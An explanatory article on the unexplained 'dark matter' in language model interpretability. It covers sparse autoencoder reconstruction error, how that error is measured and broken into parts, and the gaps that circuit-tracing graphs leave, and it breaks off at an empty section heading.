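# The unexplained part of language model computation: how it is measured, how often interventions fail to match hypotheses, and why

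## What "dark matter" means in language model interpretability

In language model interpretability, "dark matter" is the part of a model's internal activity that current explanations do not cover. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these explanations, tries to work out the steps a neural network takes to turn its input into its output. The network learns these steps in training and stores them as a very large set of unlabeled numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of recovering the steps into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, the researcher either chose the wrong parts or described them wrongly. Researchers have used "dark matter" for more than one kind of gap in this work, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

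### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for the token, which is a list of numbers (a vector), often thousands long. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of "neurons", transforms the information at each token separately.

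Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers can infer little about what the model has detected from a high value on such a neuron. Most work since has therefore looked for other units, although some researchers argue that neurons are already interpretable.

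The search for other units rests on two hypotheses, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores each property of its input as a direction in activation space. A feature is a direction taken to represent one property of the input or of the coming output. If features 1, 2, … have directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. This fits an older observation about word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen".

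The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also produces a weak signal for others. Suppose a model stores feature A as +1 on some axis and feature B as −1 on the same axis. When A is active, a later unit that detects B receives an input of −1. If that unit is a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, it removes this interference. When A and B are both active, they cancel and the model loses both, so the arrangement is useful only if they rarely occur together.

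Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They trained one to represent five features using only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As they made the features rarer, the network fit in more of them by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues left open how far this carries over to real language models.

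The linear hypothesis has also changed since 2022. Researchers found circular features in the open models Mistral and Llama, which no single direction can represent. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's Chris Olah conceded that the earlier definition had combined two claims. Under his revised definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. This allows a feature to span several dimensions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) also mentions a weaker position, that only some features are linear. If that is right, no dictionary of directions, however large, will capture all of a model's activity.

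### Learned dictionaries and interventions

If a model does store sparse features in superposition, a researcher can try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder reads the activation x and gives each feature i a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder adds up the active features' directions dᵢ in those proportions, plus a constant b:

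x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. People or other language models then label each feature from the texts that activate it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) applied the method to the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. With each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Others represented more abstract things, such as sarcasm or errors in code.

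An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability in tests on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because a transcoder can stand in for the layer's computation, researchers can chain its features together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of the transcoder to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Whatever the features fail to reconstruct goes into error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning.

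Researchers usually test the resulting hypotheses with interventions, which are deliberate changes to internal activations during a run to check a causal claim. Ablation removes a component's contribution, patching replaces it with its value from another run, and steering scales or adds a feature's direction. Ameisen and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Their graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the pathways are separate, and the last digit changed to 8, as it would be for 9 + 9.

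### Three uses of the term

Olah introduced the metaphor in July 2024, in the same Anthropic bulletin, for features too rare to extract. He considered a dictionary that had resolved 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but far less detail than Claude, which could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If the model has a feature for each, it has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer in the training text. Olah also noted that Claude knew who he was, though no "Chris Olah" feature had been found, and that some features might each store one memorised passage. The missing features might be the vast majority of all features, though each is less important because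 it is so seldom relevant. Without a large gain in the efficiency of dictionary learning, he thought, features below some level of rarity might never be extracted.

He used "dark matter" in the astronomers' original, broad sense of matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope. Early dictionaries revealed the most prominent features, like the brightest stars, and larger ones reveal fainter features, but much may remain unseen.

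There is direct support for the argument's first half. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relation between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary has to be before it has a feature for that concept. Even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, all of which Claude 3 Sonnet could list. About 65% of that dictionary's features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live ones, close to Olah's 13 million. (A feature for something that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably count as dead on this test, so the count has its own blind spot for rarity.)

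The inference from "the model can answer questions about this shop" to "the model has a feature for this shop" is weaker. The model might represent the shop as a combination of more common features, such as coffee, a street and a first name, and a dictionary could then cover it without a dedicated entry. The total is also hard to reconcile with another estimate, since two orders of magnitude above 13 million is more than a billion. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the number of things a model can represent grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. Using a guessed width of about 8,200 for Claude 3 Sonnet, it estimates about 67 million. Both figures are rough, and the second ignores constant factors, so while many features are probably missing, their number is a guess.

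Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance in activations, which researchers can measure directly. For a single token, this is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, the activation minus its reconstruction. Over many tokens, the standard summary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. The FVU was at most 0.35 for the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues.

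Reconstruction error and the features missing from a dictionary overlap only in part. A feature that fires on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to an error averaged over tokens, however badly the dictionary handles that one token. Some of the error may also not consist of features at all, as Engels and colleagues argue after splitting it into parts. Some authors nevertheless treat the error as a sign of missing features. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the "dark matter" in their graphs partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the term to unlearned linear features inside the reconstruction error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a paper on specialised SAEs, has rare concepts in its subtitle and so keeps to Olah's meaning.

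The metaphor also fits a gap that appears only when someone intervenes. An intervention mismatch occurs when the measured effect of an intervention differs from what the hypothesis predicted. The addition experiment contains a small one. If reversing "ends in 6" leaves the model adding 9 to 9, then reversing "ends in 9" should leave it adding 6 to 6 and answering 92. The model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues reasonably concluded that the neat explanation of the 98 deserves some suspicion too. Something missing from the explanation affected the output, which is close to what astronomers first meant by "dark matter".

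### How the three come apart

Interventions can fail to match a hypothesis even when reconstruction error is low. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer simple enough to check by hand. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so each output depends only on its own input. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the layer on random inputs, mixed with one recurring input that had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. When that input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that does not exist in the layer, which fires on the recurring input as a whole and outputs the whole answer. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

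Simple numbers make the consequence visible. Let the memorised feature have strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write that value into the first three outputs. On the recurring input its strength is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect. Now intervene and lower the first input to 0.9. The layer returns 0.9, 1, 1. The memorised feature drops to 0.9 and predicts 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Compare a dictionary that has learned one correct feature, ReLU(x₁), which writes only to the first output, and has missed everything else:

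| | Output for 1, 1, 1 | Squared error | Change when the first input falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer itself | 1, 1, 1 | – | −0.1, 0, 0 |
| Memorised feature | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| One correct feature | 1, 0, 0 | 2 out of 3 | −0.1, 0, 0 |

A researcher who chose between these dictionaries by reconstruction error alone would choose the wrong one, because the dictionary with no error on this input gets the causal effect wrong, while the one that loses two thirds of the output gets it right. However, the second dictionary can't explain what happens when the second input changes, because it lacks the feature for that.

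An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the steps the model actually takes, beyond giving the same output. The memorised feature is not faithful in this sense. Olah presented the toy example as preliminary, and it cannot show how often real transcoders fail in this way, but the underlying problem is general. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training does not use a feature's downstream effects, so those effects can serve as an independent check. Ameisen and colleagues say that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee that their transcoders use the same mechanism as the model.

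Causal claims about large models can also be sound when the reconstruction is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with individual features and got behaviour that matched the features' labels, although the dictionaries those features came from may have left as much as a third of the variance unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed several mechanisms in graphs that contained error nodes. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

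## Measuring how much of an activation the features miss

Reconstruction error is the easiest part of a model's unexplained computation to measure, because it requires only a trained dictionary and a sample of activations. But the result depends on how researchers compute the error, and replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions can make the model perform much worse even when the error is small.

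### The dictionary and its error

In full, an SAE's encoder and decoder are:

f(x) = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f(x) + b

W and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and the columns of D are the feature directions. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. L0 is the average number of active features per token.

Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ, with a training penalty on the sum of the strengths. That penalty also weakens features that should be fully active, so the reconstructions are too short. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k and needs no penalty. Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

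With x̄ for the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A dictionary that always returns the average activation scores 1, and one that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 0. For a transcoder, the ratio uses the layer's output in place of x.

Published figures are often not comparable because papers calculate them differently. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before measuring, so tokens with very large activations counted no more than others. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily. *Resurrecting the Salmon* puts the variance of the error in the numerator, so a reconstruction that was off by the same vector on every token would get a perfect score.

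Recent values are still well above zero. An appendix to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals for dictionaries of 8,192 features on captions from the image dataset COCO. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the residual was 0.28 with 32 active features, 0.24 with 64 and 0.22 with 128. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the corresponding residuals were 0.28, 0.23 and 0.20. If these residuals are normalised in the same way as FVU, the dictionaries missed 20% to 28% of the variance. Captions are also a much narrower kind of text than a general-purpose dictionary has to cover.

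A low FVU is also weak evidence that the model learned the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on the same architectures with random weights. In many settings the reconstruction scores were similar, even though a random network has learned nothing. Anyone who uses FVU as evidence of what a model has learned should therefore also report the FVU for a randomised copy of the model.

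A perfect reconstruction score does not determine the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction v. Take two features at the same angle θ to v, on opposite sides. When they are added in equal amounts, their parts perpendicular to v cancel and the sum lies exactly along v. This works for any θ below 90°, so infinitely many dictionaries reach zero error. But if a researcher ablates one of the two features, the other's perpendicular part no longer cancels. At θ = 75°, the squared error is then about 3.7 times the squared length of the activation. Removing both features gives a squared error equal to the squared length.

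### What the error costs the model

To measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and run the later layers on the result. They usually compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

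Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale between the normal model and one in which the researcher has set the activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases everything the model has computed so far, so the denominator of loss recovered is very large and almost any dictionary gets a high score. For example, if the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with reconstructions is 2.2, then loss recovered is 98%.

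A high percentage of recovered loss can be misleading, as Gao and colleagues showed with a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4's loss with the reconstructions inserted matched that of a normal language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute^−0.05 (again an illustrative number), a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a reducible loss only 12% higher.

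Equivalent compute is the more informative measure, but it requires loss figures for a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which most outside researchers do not have. It also measures only how much worse the predictions get, and a model with faulty activations may make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction. It is stricter than loss, which does not change if the reconstruction alters only the probabilities of incorrect tokens.

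A reconstruction with a small FVU can still make the model's predictions much worse. FVU weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, but the later layers may depend most on a direction with little variance. Suppose an activation has two parts, one with variance 99 that later layers ignore and one with variance 1 that determines the next-word prediction. A dictionary that lost only the second part would have an FVU of 0.01 but would ruin the prediction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that squared error measures distance in activation space, not whether a given piece of information can still be read from the reconstruction.

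Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and damage to the output within one dictionary design, when they held sparsity fixed and varied only the dictionary's size. The relation differs between designs, and their TopK dictionaries did less damage than the alternatives they tried at the same squared error. Comparing FVU between models can mislead because FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations. If activations vary more in a bigger model, FVU can fall even though the error has grown. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes this pattern in middle layers, where variance explained looked better in larger models but the model's behaviour was preserved less well. The log does not claim a general scaling law, but the arithmetic behind its warning is sound.

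A reconstruction can also have a high squared error but little effect on the model's output. This is typical of end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities. The drawback is that the later layers may process the reconstructed activation differently from the original and still produce the same output.

### Whether the errors are worse than random ones

Wes Gurnee's 2024 forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* reported that SAE errors changed the output of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, more than random errors of the same size. For each activation x, he compared the effect of replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ to the effect of moving x the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the output roughly two to four and a half times as much, measured by KL divergence. This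 suggested that the errors were not just noise and that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs.

The random direction was a weak comparison because it affected the model unusually little. Gurnee drew it with equal probability from all directions, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that the model was much less sensitive to directions drawn this way than to ones with the mean and covariance of real activations. An SAE's error comes from real activations, so it should be compared with a random error that varies across directions as they do.

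One version of this comparison moves the activation towards a random point, which also subtracts some of the original activation, and that subtraction does damage by itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two random points with the right covariance, or between two unrelated real activations. In their test on about 2 million tokens, directions drawn uniformly at random reproduced Gurnee's result. With the new baselines, the average harm was generally closer to that of the SAE, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal.

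Engels and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as the effect disappearing. The gap varied considerably between layers, and the experiments cover only one small model. In a forum version of their paper, Lee and Heimersheim leave open whether the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers is responsible for the variation. Still, most of the gap no longer seems "pathological", because an SAE error does about as much harm as a random shift along the directions in which activations normally vary, though that harm is considerable.

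### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues (TMLR, 2025) asked whether the error has any structure. They used 329 public dictionaries for three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested the fits on the rest.

A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. This range best describes the middle layers, because predictions were much poorer in the first few layers and accuracy dropped steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, generally did worse than the full activation, though token identity did better in the first few layers.

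Engels and colleagues next predicted the error vector by multiplying the activation x by a fitted matrix. This captured between 15% and 72% of the variance, and less of it for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. The figure should be high if the dictionary ignores whole regions of activation space, because the ignored part of x is then a projection of x, which a matrix can compute exactly. Shrinkage would also make the error linearly predictable, since an error of 0.1x is the activation scaled down. But the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and they found about 0.5.

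What remains after the matrix has done its best is the nonlinear error. As an illustration, take a dictionary with an FVU of 0.25 whose error is half linearly predictable. The nonlinear part is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the activation's total variance. (The multiplication is only approximate when applied to the published figures, because Engels and colleagues average their scores over dimensions that differ in variance.)

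In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, this nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. The total error fell towards a floor above it. That gives a split into three components, with invented numbers that continue the example:

| Component | How to estimate it | Likely source | Small dictionary | Extremely large dictionary |
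|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The part that vanishes as the dictionary grows | Features not yet learned | 0.07 | 0 |
| Remaining linear error | The gap between the floor and the nonlinear error | Dense structure that a few directions cannot capture | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Nonlinear error | What the matrix fails to predict | Mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned | 0.125 | 0.125 |
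| Total FVU | | | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The example also shows why a larger dictionary has a less predictable error. The linear part of the error shrinks while the nonlinear part stays the same, so the linear share falls from 50% to about 31%.

The "likely source" column is a hypothesis. To check it, Engels and colleagues used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations whose true features they knew. They hid some features from the SAE and added noise either to its input, to imitate dense structure, or to its output, to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even with no noise added. The method therefore depends on how real features are arranged, which nobody can inspect directly.

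Three further tests compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The first again involved predicting squared length. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each with a fixed strength sᵢ whenever it is on, then its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can compute this exactly. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than the linear error's, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

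Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, where each part made up about half of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear part. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points lower when Llama 3.1 70B described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would fire. Both differences are modest. The SAE for the linear part still left more than half of the variance unexplained, so calling that part "features still to be learned" may be optimistic.

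The last test restored one part of the error at a time while the model ran. Restoring each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore also affects what later layers compute.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error, with limited success. They first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best features for each activation. Total FVU fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. They then predicted the error from SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model, which explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error. The layer's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure overstates the method's success because the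 reconstruction is part of the formula that defines the error.

### Whether larger dictionaries remove it

The idea of a floor goes back to Gao and colleagues. They trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that a power law fitted the errors much better with a constant added. With n features, k of them active, their fit for the normalised squared error is approximately

L(n, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

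The second term does not contain n, so adding features cannot reduce it. For k = 128 it is 0.18. With a dictionary of 16 million features, the first term adds about 0.05, for a total of 0.23, so on this fit about three quarters of the error comes from the second term. Extrapolating to a billion features, far more than any of the trained dictionaries had, still gives a total of 0.20.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, and tentatively suggested that activations contain some unstructured noise or another kind of structure that sparse features fit badly. The floor can't hold for every dictionary size, because, as they note, an infinitely wide dictionary could store a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one with a single active feature. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. The fit describes the range they tested, and beyond it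 a falling error might reflect memorisation. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the dictionaries differed greatly in size. Larger dictionaries therefore mostly reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones do. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

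The evidence for a floor is weaker outside the middle layers. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Allowing more active features also lowers the error, but reconstruction becomes trivial when the number allowed approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. For the middle layers, the evidence suggests that larger dictionaries alone will leave a substantial part of the activation unexplained whenever few enough features are active to keep them readable.

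### Dictionaries for a single subject

Instead of enlarging a dictionary, a researcher can train it on a narrower range of text, where features that are rare in general become common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics text, searched a large web corpus for similar passages and collected 13.9 million tokens. Then they continued training an existing 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B on those passages.

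With the same number of active features, the specialised SAE damaged the model's predictions on physics text less than an SAE given further training on the whole web corpus. Searching for training passages by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, and the keyword version did much worse on physics text in an unfamiliar format. Muhamed and colleagues also looked at which words each feature makes the model more likely to output next. The specialised features covered many more of the rare words in physics papers, which is direct evidence that some missing features can be found without a billion-feature dictionary.

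*Resurrecting the Salmon* tested the idea on medicine, using about 50 million tokens of clinical questions and answers. Its SAEs, applied to layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, explained about 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries. They also recovered more of the loss, and less of their error was linearly predictable. The last result fits the account of Engels and colleagues, because a dictionary that has learned more of the relevant features should leave less linearly predictable error.

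It is unclear whether specialisation also shrinks the nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports in one place that its medical dictionaries have a higher nonlinear FVU than Gemma Scope's, and in another that their nonlinear remainder is smaller. These statements contradict each other if nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's total variance, as the paper defines it, but both could be true if "higher" refers to the nonlinear share of a smaller error. To find out, a researcher would have to compute the nonlinear FVU of the medical and Gemma Scope dictionaries on the same medical text.

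## Measuring how much of a computation a circuit misses

The fraction of variance unexplained describes one activation at a time, but explaining a model's behaviour usually involves a chain of steps, in which one feature activates another, which makes a word more likely. Researchers call a network of such steps a circuit. A gap at any step can break the chain, so dictionaries that reconstruct each layer fairly well may still leave most of the route from prompt to answer unexplained. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, includes two scores that measure these gaps, but they miss some of what the method leaves out.

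### How circuit tracing builds a graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, so covering a whole model takes one per layer. A CLT covers all the layers at once, and each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l and ŷˡ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output yˡ, then

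aˡ = σ(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹ˡ a¹ + D²ˡ a² + … + Dˡˡ aˡ

Here aˡ holds the strengths of layer l's features, Eˡ is their encoder, and Dᵏˡ holds the directions that features from layer k write into layer l. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) suits cross-layer superposition, the hypothesis that a model computes some features with neurons in several layers. It also gives a simpler representation of amplification, in which successive layers strengthen the same signal. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so an early signal fades in relative terms unless later layers repeat it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer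 1.

The shorter path is easier to read but can hide real steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT's graph shows none of this. It is also unclear what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. In a 2025 joint replication report hosted by Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. One possible reason is that CLTs capture a linear part of each MLP, but adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders did not bring the same benefit.

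In the second step, the researchers replace every MLP in the model with the CLT's reconstruction. Errors build up in this "replacement model" because each layer receives activations distorted by earlier errors, and the CLT wasn't trained on such activations.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers then correct the replacement model. For each layer and token, they record the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed vector called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. The corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. A CLT with random weights would match them too, because the error nodes would supply everything its features got wrong, so the match is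 not evidence of understanding. The error nodes are unique to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, so a new prompt needs new ones.

With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's input is a simple sum. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s's decoder directions to t's encoder direction, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into t add up to its input before the activation function.

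Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and label them. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. In the diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying their first letter, and these lead to "say DAG".

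### What the steps leave out

Error nodes are the most visible gap, because a path traced back to one ends there. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already used them in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which builds circuits from SAE features. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, and treated the error as a node whose effect on the output they could estimate. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those in the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

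The error varies between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open model. With ten active features allowed per layer, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Abstract features tend to be in the middle layers, while features in the early and late layers mostly relate to specific words. A graph may therefore be least complete where the more interesting steps happen. When the number of active features could vary between layers but the total stayed the same, the FVU in layers 15 to 19 fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

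Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits why the model moved information from one token to another, and shows only what moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". In much simpler models, an attention head finds "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", and the graph omits this step entirely.

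The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed they were crucial. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

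Explaining an attention pattern with features is possible in principle. An attention head computes its score for a pair of tokens as qᵀMk, where q and k are the activations at the two tokens and M is a fixed matrix. If q = Σ fᵢdᵢ + e and k = Σ gⱼdⱼ + e′, where e and e′ are reconstruction errors, then

qᵀMk = Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢᵀMdⱼ) + terms containing e or e′

Each pair of features contributes separately to the attention score. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens, and the remaining terms of the score contain the reconstruction errors. Several heads may also jointly determine where a model attends, so studying one head can mislead.

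Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) took this pairwise approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Nobody had yet reproduced this attention extension on open models when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their replication report.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but an ordinary graph does not include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

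Pruning and grouping remove information that the full graph contains. Researchers can easily measure the loss from pruning by treating the removed nodes as errors, but the loss from grouping is harder to assess. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their hand-made diagrams because these omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem" in an addition prompt. Grouping also depends on feature labels, which are usually much coarser than the features' actual behaviour.

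| Step | What it leaves out | Do the graph scores count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing MLPs with features | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct | Yes, as error nodes |
| Freezing attention | Why the model attends where it does | No |
| Showing only active features | Features whose suppression matters | No |
| Pruning | Weaker nodes and edges | Only if removed nodes count as errors |
| Grouping and labelling | Ungrouped features, and detail within groups | Ungrouped features in some versions, lost detail never |

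### Completeness and replacement scores

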